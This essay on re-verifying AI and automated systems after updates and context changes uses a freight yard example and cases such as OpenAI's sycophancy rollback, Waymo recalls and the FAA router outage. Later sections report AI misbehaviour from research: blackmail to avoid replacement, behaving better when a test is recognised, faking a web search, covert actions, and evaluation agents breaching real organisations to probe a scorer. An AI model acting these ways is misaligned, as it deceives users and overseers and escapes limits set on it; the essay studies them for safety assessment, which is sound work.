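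The operator also has to count how often the protection acts. The record shows one unsafe instruction in 40,000, so a week's 2,800 instructions should rarely contain one. If the new program blocks three in its first week, either the system has become worse or the old record missed most of its failures. The wagons would have stayed off the closed tracks, but the operator should stop the system again because the estimated failure rate was wrong.

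## Evidence after the system is updated

Three weeks after the near miss, the supplier of the yard's model offers a new version and says it follows instructions better. The operator would like to install it and move on. The update may have removed the fault behind the track 7 instruction, hidden it, or added another. The operator can't tell which from a list of changes, because the original fault was never identified.

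A fault is hardest to notice when the update hides it without fixing it. Suppose old lookups caused the incident, and the new version happens to query the register more often when few requests are waiting. It will have a fresh list of closures in every test with few requests, but will still reuse old lists when it is busy. A period without incidents after the update is also weak evidence that the fault is gone. If the system sends one unsafe instruction in 40,000 and the update changes nothing, there is still a 37 percent chance that the next 100 days will pass without one.

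The update also weakens the evidence the operator already has. The commissioning tests, operating history and re-tests all describe the old version.

### Thirty thousand old runs and five hundred new ones

A record of 30,000 instructions with no unsafe ones, which is better than the yard's, would support an upper limit of one unsafe instruction in 10,000 at 95 percent confidence. If the operator then installed the new version and it passed 500 regression tests, those tests would support a limit of only about 0.6 percent, or one in 167, by the same formula. At the yard's normal rate of instructions, that limit would allow more than two unsafe instructions a day.

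The new version may be just as safe, but the operator knows much less about it. Adding the 500 tests to the 30,000 runs would assume that the update changed nothing important. Discarding the old record would treat the new version as if nobody had ever used anything like it. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, say that IEC 61508 accepts operating experience only from an identical system under identical conditions, which is a stricter reading of the standard than Omron's. They object that the old record is still relevant, though less so, because a small change can radically reduce reliability but rarely does.

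If updates are frequent, discarding the record at each one leaves too little evidence. If the supplier replaces the model every two weeks, each version sends about 5,600 instructions. Even a perfect record over that time supports a limit of only about one in 1,900, so no version would stay in service long enough to meet the yard's threshold on its own record.

### What regression tests can detect

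For ordinary software, a regression test is usually a case that the old version handled correctly, and one run is often enough. A language model's replies to the same prompt vary, so each case needs to be run repeatedly.

The operator learns more by running both versions on the same cases and examining those where the results differ. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), which deals with AI agents that reuse their benchmarks, splits this comparison into d, the share of cases on which the versions differ, and q, the share of those differences that favour the new version. The average gain is (2q − 1)d. If the versions differ on 40 of 500 cases and the new one does better on 26 of them, d is 8 percent, q is 65 percent, and the gain is 2.4 percentage points. If the two versions were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about 4 percent of the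 time.

The improvement is probably real, but the new version also failed 14 cases that the old one passed. The engineers should read all 14, because one of these failures might send wagons onto a closed track.

Reusing the same cases to test each update also raises the chance that one will pass by luck. If a developer tries 20 updates that are no better than the current version, and each has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass. Reserving some cases for the final candidate reduces this risk.

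The saved request from 14:06 also belongs in the test set. If the old version reliably fails on it and the new version never does, the update has removed at least one way the failure can happen. But the yard's duplicate of the old system never chose track 7, so a pass by the new version would provide almost no evidence about the fault.

### Arguing that the new version is no worse

Salako and colleagues accept the old version's record as evidence for the new version if engineers can justify a stated level of confidence, φ, that the new version is no worse. Their possible grounds for this confidence include better development methods, the repair of known defects, and an added safety monitor that works independently. Repairs sometimes introduce new bugs, so φ should reflect how often similar repairs have made systems worse.

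*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) strengthens the statement. Under the paper's "unconditional improvement", φ does not depend on how safe the old version really was. Suppose the yard's engineers were 90 percent confident that the old version's failure probability was at most 1 in 100,000, and are 95 percent confident that the new version is no worse. They want to know whether the new version fails less than once in 10,000 instructions. The worst case consistent with their beliefs has three possibilities.

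| Possibility | Weight before the evidence | Chance of 30,000 clean old runs and 500 clean new ones | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions fail once in 100,000 | 0.855 | 74% | 0.630 |
| The old version fails once in 100,000, the new one just over once in 10,000 | 0.045 | 70% | 0.032 |
| Both fail just over once in 10,000 | 0.100 | 4.7% | 0.005 |

The first possibility has 94.5 percent of the remaining weight, so the engineers can be 94.5 percent confident in the new version. Without the old record or any prior beliefs, they could be only about 5 percent confident in the same claim after 500 clean tests.

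The old record nearly eliminates the third possibility but can do nothing about the second, in which the old version really was good and the update spoiled it. Only runs of the new version can count against that. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues give the limit for an endlessly long clean record on the old version. If ε is the good failure probability, p the unacceptable one and n the number of clean runs on the new version, the confidence approaches

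φ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [φ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^n].

If φ is 95 percent and n is 500, this is 95.2 percent, so a longer old record would add less than one percentage point.

The result therefore depends mostly on φ. To reach 95 percent confidence after 30,000 clean old runs, the operator needs no clean runs on the new version if φ is 99 percent, about 1,550 if φ is 95 percent, and about 9,100 if φ is 90 percent. At 90 percent the old record is of no use, because engineers who applied their original 90 percent confidence directly to the new version would need only 8,300 runs.

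Engineers might make only the looser claim that systems built with the new methods are usually no worse than systems built with the old ones. An extraordinarily good record for the old system can then lower confidence in the new one, because it suggests that the old system was an exception the new one may not match. In one of Salako and colleagues' examples, where the target is less than one fatal event in 100 million miles, confidence in the new version peaks after the old one has driven roughly 500 million clean miles, and then falls.

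The yard's strongest case for a high φ is the separate blocking program. The program can only stop instructions, not write them, so any unsafe instruction that gets past it is one the old system would also have sent. This argument does not apply to a new model. Training may have changed any of its billions of numbers, and the new model may fail on requests that the old one handled well. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues also note that developers may change a vehicle to improve its performance, which does not necessarily make it safer.

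The engineers could estimate φ from earlier updates. If three of the last 40 made unsafe instructions more common, φ would be about 92 percent. But few operators have such a history. The yard's real record also includes a failure, which already undermines much of the engineers' confidence in the old version.

### OpenAI's sycophancy update

The cause was at least partly known in each of the following cases, so these cases are evidence about checking a fix or update, not about restarting a system after an unexplained failure. They are still useful because verifying a fix should be easier when engineers know what they are trying to fix.

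On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the launch.

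| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed test sets, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new model |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some said the model felt "slightly off"; some were concerned about its tone and style |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None in the launch process |

The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI had to decide whether to act on the good scores or on the testers' unease. It launched the model, and later said that this was the wrong decision.

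A larger user trial might not have helped, because people often like being agreed with, so the trial's measure of success could rise as the fault got worse. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. It suspected that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. User approval had thus helped both to shape the model and to judge it, so a trial based on approval could miss faults that training on approval had helped cause.

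Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, uses that term for checks that give normal results while a system is failing. One example is a system whose accuracy stayed between 86 and 88 percent while the diversity of its output fell by a factor of 6.5. Bajaj distinguishes failures that no available signal could reveal from those that a known but missing monitor would catch. Sycophancy was of the second kind. OpenAI's published behaviour policy discouraged it, and researchers at the company were studying related problems, but nobody had made it part of the launch tests. (Bajaj also classifies 53 percent of 36 public incidents as silent, but incidents that reach courts or published postmortems are not a representative sample.)

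OpenAI watched early use for two days. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect quickly, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the evidence is qualitative and the scores look good.

### Waymo and the school buses

In September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta passed a school bus stopped with its lights flashing and stop arm out. NHTSA opened an evaluation in October. By early December, officials in Texas had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reports Waymo's explanation that a software issue had contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a bus and then driving on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report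 25E084* (2025) limits the defect to software released on or after 20 August and before 5 November, and reports that no collisions had resulted.

Waymo's remedy was new software, which it had installed on all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November, before filing the recall on 10 December. Installation is easy to prove, but it shows only that the cars had the new version. As evidence that the new version worked, Waymo told The Independent that it had seen "material improvement in our performance since our software update" (*Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*), but the statement gave no rate for encounters with school buses.

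The school district in Austin disagreed. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, a memo of 20 November listed five violations since 5 November, when Waymo reported that the updates were in place. Some of those cars may not have had the new software, because Waymo didn't finish installing it until 17 November. Later violations are stronger evidence. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses for four hours of tests with two cars, and two or three more violations followed. A bus camera recorded another on 19 December, and by mid-January the total was 24.

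Waymo described the session with the buses as data collection on light patterns and conditions, so it may not have been meant to verify the fix. It would have been weak verification, because even with 200 encounters in those four hours, a car that wrongly passed one bus in 100 would have had about a 13 percent chance of making no mistakes.

The violation on 12 January had a different immediate cause. A Waymo stopped for the bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on, according to preliminary NTSB findings reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. A driving software update could not have corrected the assistant's answer, but it could have stopped the car from relying on that answer.

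On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified occurred after the remedy date. If the reports are accurate, the remedy was not a complete fix, though it could still have been a partial one. The defective software was in use for about three months. If the weekly number of incidents then halved and stayed at that level for six months or more, at least half of the total would still come after the remedy.

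Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which also notes that the query is not a finding. The lack of citations may reflect a real improvement, but those months include the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited. The best measure would be the number of illegal passes per encounter with a stopped bus, before and after each update.

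### Waymo and the floods

*Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters* (Ferrell, 2026) reports that on 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio drove into water on a flooded road with a 40 mph limit and was swept into a creek. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because the software could let a car slow down for standing water on a higher-speed road but still drive into it.

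The first remedy mainly limited where and when the cars could drive. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions, changed its maps and kept cars away from places where flash floods might occur. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) dates these changes to the day of the incident. The full remedy was still under development in mid-May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026).

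This was a sensible way to operate with a known but unrepaired fault, as long as Waymo could predict where the water would be. About a week later, two of its cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta. Waymo then suspended service there and in five other cities. It had believed it could fix the software without interrupting service, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*.

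The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* reports that one car blocked a flooded intersection in San Francisco on 18 November and another was disabled elsewhere in the city. Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before it paused the service. These later incidents don't prove that the recall remedy had failed, because the recall concerned higher-speed roads and at least one of the cars was at a city intersection. But a passenger would probably see them as the same problem. Defining a defect narrowly makes the fix easier to verify, but it also allows the manufacturer to classify a similar incident as something new.

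### When going back is enough

A rollback replaces an updated system with an earlier version. It is most useful when the failure began after an update and the earlier version has a good record. The old tests and operating history apply again once the operator has restored every part that changed and checked the weights, serving software, instructions and tools against the baseline. If the rollback also stops the failure, that is evidence that the update caused it.

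Rollback helps the yard much less after the track 7 incident, because the accepted version is the one that sent the instruction. Returning to it after a bad update would restore both conformance to the design and the unknown fault.

A rollback may also be incomplete. If the new version has written notes that the old one now reads, or the register's format has changed, the old model can receive text that nobody tested it on.

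Even a complete rollback restores only the fixed parts of the system, such as its software, and not its operating conditions. Suppose that in the old version, one instruction in 100,000 is unsafe when it relies on a fresh lookup, and one in 1,000 when it relies on a reused lookup. If 1 percent of instructions rely on reused lookups, about one in 50,000 is unsafe overall. If a busier timetable raises that share to 10 percent, the overall rate rises to about one in 9,200, which breaches the yard's threshold even though the software is identical.

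In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, Popov (2025) similarly criticizes methods that use a single failure rate for all conditions. He uses invented examples to show that even conservative Bayesian methods can be too optimistic when conditions vary.

A system's past record can still provide some evidence after its surroundings change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a driverless car that moves from winter to summer traffic with the same software. The share of situations that are difficult falls from 14 to 9 percent, and the assessors are 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous. In this example, 1,000 clean winter runs provide as much evidence as about 120 clean summer runs. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

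OpenAI's rollback also restored an older model after people's use of ChatGPT had changed. The company wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, so a level of flattery that had once been a minor annoyance could now do more harm.

If Waymo had gone back to the software it used before 20 August, it would have had a different problem. Texas schools reopen in August, so few school buses were on the road during that software's last weeks of use, and a summer without incidents would have been little evidence of how it handled them.

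### What the rules require after a change

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if it is made after the system goes on the market, the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment, and it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented do not count. Another company that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

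This definition is hard to apply after an unexplained incident. The provider must judge whether the update affects compliance, but it may not know this until it has done much of the testing a new assessment would involve. A planned retraining could also fall outside the definition even though nobody knows whether the retraining removed the fault.

Under a US law passed in December 2022, a maker of medical devices can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to the FDA's guidance, the plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the maker will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission if it follows the plan.

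The plan's main advantage is that the maker must choose its tests and pass marks before seeing the results. A developer with a plan like this could not decide after a disappointing test that the score was close enough. But the plan covers only changes the maker foresaw and performance it thought to measure. An emergency fix for an unexplained failure will often need a separate submission, and OpenAI's update would have passed under a plan that had no test for sycophancy.

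UN Regulation No. 156, which applies in the European Union, Japan and elsewhere, requires vehicle manufacturers to have an audited system for managing software updates. They must record which software each vehicle type uses and assess whether an update affects anything the authorities approved. If it does, they may need an extended or new approval. If an update fails or is interrupted, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. This protects against failed installations, but not against faulty updates that install correctly.

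The United States does not apply this regulation. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA does not normally approve software updates before release. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it within five working days and provide a remedy, and NHTSA can investigate later if the remedy seems inadequate. In the school bus case, NHTSA's query came almost a year after Waymo had finished installing the fix.

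None of these rules sets the number of clean runs a new version needs, so the yard's operator would have to specify one in its contract with the supplier. The operator could run the new version alongside the old one, on the same requests and register data, without sending the instructions the new version proposes. At 400 requests a day, it would take 75 days to collect 30,000 proposals, or about four days to collect the 1,550 that would be enough with a good argument and a clean record for the old version. The supplier would also have to agree not to change the new version during the trial.

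## Systems whose behaviour depends on context

On Friday 13 November 2026, a technician connected a new network device at a remote radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The problems that followed led the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to halt departures nationwide. The FAA had tested this type of device for a year, and technicians had installed it 68 times without a problem. AI played no part in the failure, but the case shows that success in one context may be weak evidence of how a system will behave in another.

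### A device that had worked 68 times

L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, was replacing old copper lines with optical fibre. The new devices, made by Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) subsidiary Juniper, connect the older parts of the network to the newer ones. The Cyprus Mail reports a year of testing at the FAA's technical centre, and the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground* (2026) reports at least 68 earlier installations.

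At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, older equipment on the network began to receive 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds, according to MeriTalk. Radar and radio links became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. Aircraft already in the air landed safely, and departures resumed at 8:15 p.m. Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights over three days.

After 68 installations without a failure, the formula for a clean record still allows a chance of up to 4.3 percent that the next one fails. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports that the whole programme covers more than 3,600 devices, so the clean record was compatible with about 155 failures across the programme.

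Officials also quoted larger numbers, which were weaker evidence than they sounded. L3Harris had installed 400 of the devices, but only 69 were operational. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the contractor had done this kind of work thousands of times, a count that must include other equipment.

Even the 68 successful installations may have been vulnerable to later changes hundreds of miles away. L3Harris had replaced equipment in Amarillo, Texas, about three weeks earlier, and it malfunctioned on the same afternoon, apparently because of the work in El Dorado.

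### Restarting before anyone knew the cause

The FAA disabled a broadcasting function on the devices where the trouble started and, as a precaution, on about 60 similar ones. L3Harris cut off the El Dorado and Amarillo sites, and the network stabilised. Business Standard's *FAA halts installation of Juniper routers after air traffic disruption* (2026) adds that the FAA paused further installations and relied on Cisco routers that had been in place for 25 years.

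Four days after the failure, Duffy said that engineers had recreated it but did not yet know the root cause. They could turn off the function that spread the problem, so flights resumed long before anyone could explain why this site differed from the others.

The explanations that followed did not fully agree. L3Harris (2026) blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the change from copper to fibre. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said the preliminary finding was a bad installation. Duffy blamed how L3Harris had configured the device, according to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control*. In its own analysis, Cisco criticised where L3Harris had put devices with the broadcasting feature turned on, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*.

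| Source of the explanation | What went wrong | What would help if this is right |
|---|---|---|
| L3Harris | Two types of router did not work together | Modified software |
| Bedford | The technician forced the installation through on a fibre line with an undetected fault | Testing the line first, and stopping when the device will not configure itself |
| Duffy | L3Harris configured and placed a sound device wrongly | An independent check of the settings |
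| Cisco | The broadcasting feature was on at the edge of the network, where it did not belong | A review of where the design permits it |

HPE said its device had functioned as the installer configured it. This is a claim about compliance, and it is consistent with most of the table. HPE has an obvious interest in making it, but AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that Duffy also told senators the equipment was not defective. HPE's chief executive, Antonio Neri, said that a multicasting feature, which sends the same message to many recipients, was on although the device did not need it for its intended use, AVweb reported. If so, an engineer who compared the device with its approved settings could have found that it matched them exactly and still missed the danger, because the settings were the problem.

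Bedford's account suggests why 68 good installations revealed so little. On 21 October the technician tried to install the device in El Dorado, failed, and suspended the work. He returned on 13 November without knowing that the main fibre line had a fault, which kept the device from configuring itself properly. He eventually forced the installation through, and the resulting traffic on a backup copper line flooded the network. The relevant evidence is therefore the number of earlier installations that also had a faulty main line and a copper backup. Three such installations would support an upper limit of 63 percent on the failure rate in those conditions, while with none the record would contain no evidence about that rate.

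The failed attempt in October was also a warning. It was the only installation known to have gone wrong at that site, and the technician repeated it without knowing why it had failed.

These findings are still preliminary. The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* reports that Duffy complained the contractor would not hand over its logs, and that Bedford said the FAA had been unable to interview the technician. L3Harris replied that FAA officials had been reviewing the logs at its headquarters since 14 November. Duffy nevertheless assured senators that this particular incident would not happen again. With the broadcasting function off, his assurance is believable for an exact repetition, but it is less reassuring about the next unusual site, especially since Bedford said the safeguards adopted after a similar router failure in 2009 had not been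 effective, according to WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*.

### Thirty runs in the context that matters

The freight yard's operator could make the same mistake with a much longer record. A clean record of 30,000 instructions supports an overall limit of one in 10,000. But if only 30 of those instructions came within ten minutes of a new track closure, the limit for that context is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5 percent.

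| Clean runs in the context | Upper limit on the failure rate there (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | No limit |
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The two limits are consistent. If one instruction in 1,000 follows a recent closure and 9.5 percent of those are unsafe, the overall rate of unsafe instructions is about one in 10,500, which meets the yard's threshold. The system could satisfy its acceptance terms and still send wagons towards a newly arrived work crew in almost one in ten of the instructions it gives after a recent closure.

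At 400 instructions a day, the yard would need about 205 years of normal service to collect 30,000 instructions that follow a recent closure. Engineers can collect them much faster by entering simulated closures on a duplicate system, but they need to know which context to create, and after an unverified failure they may be guessing.

The number of contexts also multiplies as conditions combine. Suppose five conditions might matter in the yard, including the age of the last closure, the number of waiting requests and the length of the conversation. If engineers divide each condition into four ranges, there are 1,024 combinations. If 30,000 test runs cover them evenly, each combination gets about 29 runs, and the limit for each is again close to 10 percent.

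An engineer could object that this is too pessimistic, because most failures do not need five conditions at once. If two are enough, each pair of values appears in about 1,875 of the 30,000 runs, and the limit on the failure rate for any one pair falls to 0.16 percent. Evidence can also carry over between contexts when there is good reason to think they are alike. A test result for a request to use track 4 on a Tuesday probably applies to Wednesdays too. The ground stop shows the risk of assuming that contexts are alike, because the FAA and its contractor had treated El Dorado like any other routine site.

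### The San Francisco blackout

The number of other users can also be part of the context. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to roughly a third of San Francisco and turned off its traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. A car that is unsure can ask a remote employee to confirm what it sees.

Waymo's cars handled more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the San Francisco outage, according to the company's statement in the Cyprus Mail. But they sent a spike of confirmation requests, the replies came late, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that Waymo had more than 800 vehicles in the Bay Area.

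Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) describes text messages in which the mayor told Waymo's co-chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused its service at about 6 p.m. and resumed it the next day. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, summarising a Fast Company investigation, reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more and says that people had to move about 60 cars by hand. These second-hand figures do not show how many of the stops were at unlit traffic lights.

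A design that works for a single car can fail when a whole fleet relies on it. Suppose ten employees each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If five cars send requests in the same minute, an employee can start on each one immediately. If 100 cars do, the last one waits five minutes in the middle of an intersection. The cars behind it may then get stuck and send requests of their own.

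A tester could send one car through a dark intersection 10,000 times without seeing this problem. The 7,000 successful crossings during the blackout were not independent, because the cars shared a pool of employees and the same streets. They are therefore poor evidence of how the fleet would cope with another blackout.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of disabled signals. The company also acknowledged that its confirmation process dated from early deployment and needed to match its current fleet size. It planned an update that would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This should shorten the queue of confirmation requests, but cars that send fewer of them will also act on more of their own mistakes. Koopman, who criticised Toyota's throttle design,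 argued that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, called for backup remote operations in a catastrophic failure.

The yard's reused lookups are a similar weakness. They are most likely when many drivers ask for instructions at once, and engineers who test one request at a time will rarely reproduce those conditions.

### When the wording is part of the context

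Engineers can at least list the cables and settings around a network device, but they cannot list every possible context for a language model. That context includes every word the model receives, and most combinations of words have never occurred before.

Small differences in input can change how well a model performs. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar and colleagues changed only the format of test questions, such as the spacing, capital letters and punctuation between the parts. For one model, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst formats reached 76 percentage points. That model is old and small by current standards, but the yard's engineers would still be wise to test with the abbreviations and misspellings that drivers actually use.

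How instructions are spread across a conversation can affect a model's performance more than how they are worded. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues took tasks that models could do from one complete instruction and split each instruction into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one at a time. Across six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance fell by 39 percent. When the researchers put the same pieces into a single message, the models did nearly as well as with the original instruction, so the rewording explains little of the drop. Models tended to guess too early, then build on the guess after new information contradicted it.

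A driver in the yard might first ask where to put eleven wagons, then mention a short locomotive, then say that the usual track is full. A test set made of complete requests would not cover requests spread over several messages like this. The length of the conversation can also affect the answer. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find a fact in a text when the question shared few words with the fact. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 99.3 percent correctly with short texts but 69.7 percent with texts of about 32,000 tokens.

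Suppliers have since replaced the models in these studies, so the studies' numbers should not be applied to current models. The operator can measure these effects in its own system by testing the same request at the start of a shift's conversation, after an hour and after eight hours, and reporting the three results separately.

### When the model recognises the test

Testing is also a context, and researchers call a model's ability to detect it evaluation awareness. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, a set of tests without failures puts an upper limit on its failure rate only in tests.

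Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each was to be a test. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that it would rate a random test above a random real conversation 83 percent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. The models could recognise many tests when asked, but the study does not show that they would consider the question unprompted or that the answer would affect their behaviour.

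In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a model working for a fictional company learned that an executive planned to replace it and discovered something embarrassing about him. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This is only a correlation, because what the model wrote determined each run's group. In runs where it was already reluctant to blackmail him, it might also have looked for reasons to doubt the story.

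To find out whether a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested, researchers have to change that belief while keeping the task the same. OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research did this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They had trained a model, o3, not to take covert actions such as hiding information from its user, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. The trained model also remarked more often that it was being tested, so they edited its written reasoning to add or remove such remarks and let it continue. The model took fewer covert actions with these remarks in its reasoning than without them. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the model getting better at recognising tests.

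In about 13 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it might be in a test, according to Anthropic's system card for the model (2025). Researchers then changed numbers inside the model, rather than its text, to weaken patterns associated with recognising tests. Misbehaviour became more common in some scenarios, though it was generally no more common than in earlier Claude models.

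One weakness of this kind of experiment is that altering a pattern may disturb the model in other ways. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua and colleagues checked the method on a model whose behaviour in real use they already knew, because they had trained it to add optional notes to its code in tests but not in real use. When they weakened the model's awareness of being tested, it wrote code as it would in real use, even if the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. This is encouraging, but a habit trained on purpose may be easier to switch off than one that developed by itself.

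By 2026 the problem had begun to limit what outside testers would conclude. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that Apollo Research found no flagrant misbehaviour in preliminary tests. However, Apollo saw the model mention being tested so often that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Reporting this caveat was sound, because publishing the clean result alone would have encouraged people to rely on it.

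Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests but recognises 2,970 of them as tests. In the worst case, it always behaves well when it recognises a test, so only the other 30 provide evidence about its behaviour in real use. The upper limit on its failure rate then rises from 0.1 percent to 9.5 percent. The tester cannot reliably identify those 30 tests, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

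Nothing about the yard suggests that its model was hiding anything, but the model could still have behaved differently in tests without intending to deceive. If every test request is a tidy sentence and every real one is a hurried message, the model may check the closures more carefully in the tests. Believing that it is being tested could also make a model behave worse, because it may mistake a real system for part of an exercise and take risks there that it would otherwise avoid.

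### Making tests more like real use

Developers can avoid some of these problems by testing on real traffic. *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025) describes how OpenAI takes past conversations, removes identifying details, has the new model write the next reply and then grades it. The model rarely remarked that these conversations were tests, presumably because nearly everything in them was real. The check also found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and behaved as if it had searched for the answer, a habit few people would have written a test for.

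Real traffic still samples only the past. The yard's 40,000 recorded instructions would include only about 40 that followed a recent closure. If the system responded safely to all of them, the upper limit on its rate of unsafe responses after a closure would be 7.2 percent. Engineers could rewrite each instruction in ten ways, but the 400 versions would cover only those 40 situations. As with replays, the method is also harder to use for agents, because their actions change what happens next.

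Developers have to write convincing tests for situations that have not yet occurred. They can check these tests by asking a model to distinguish them from real use, as Needham and colleagues did. A score near 0.5 suggests that this model can't tell the difference. A later model may detect clues that it missed, such as a repeated company name or an empty mailbox, so developers have to repeat the check after every update.

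Staged release avoids the question of whether a test is realistic, because the early users are real. It can find common failures while few people are exposed to them. It did not help in El Dorado, although the 69 operational devices were in effect an early stage of a programme of 3,600. A small stage is also a poor test for problems that arise when many systems operate at once. A fleet of 20 robotaxis could have driven through a blacked-out city without overloading the remote employees.

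Monitoring can catch what the earlier stages missed if someone notices the trouble in time. In its analysis of the ground stop, Cisco blamed L3Harris's slow detection for prolonging it, and an FAA employee helped to identify the source hours after the trouble began. An operator can do better by monitoring context as well as failures. The yard could count how many tested instructions match each new request in closure age, traffic and conversation length, and send the request to a person if too few match.

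That person then becomes a shared resource. If a storm closes six tracks at once, almost every request may fall outside the tested range, and the drivers will wait in a queue as the robotaxis did. The yard needs to limit how many requests can wait. It can leave the other wagons standing, whereas a robotaxi that stops in an intersection may not be safe.

### How the laboratories paused and restarted

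AI developers faced these problems in their own test environments in the summer of 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported.

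METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined the first case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack's main purpose seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

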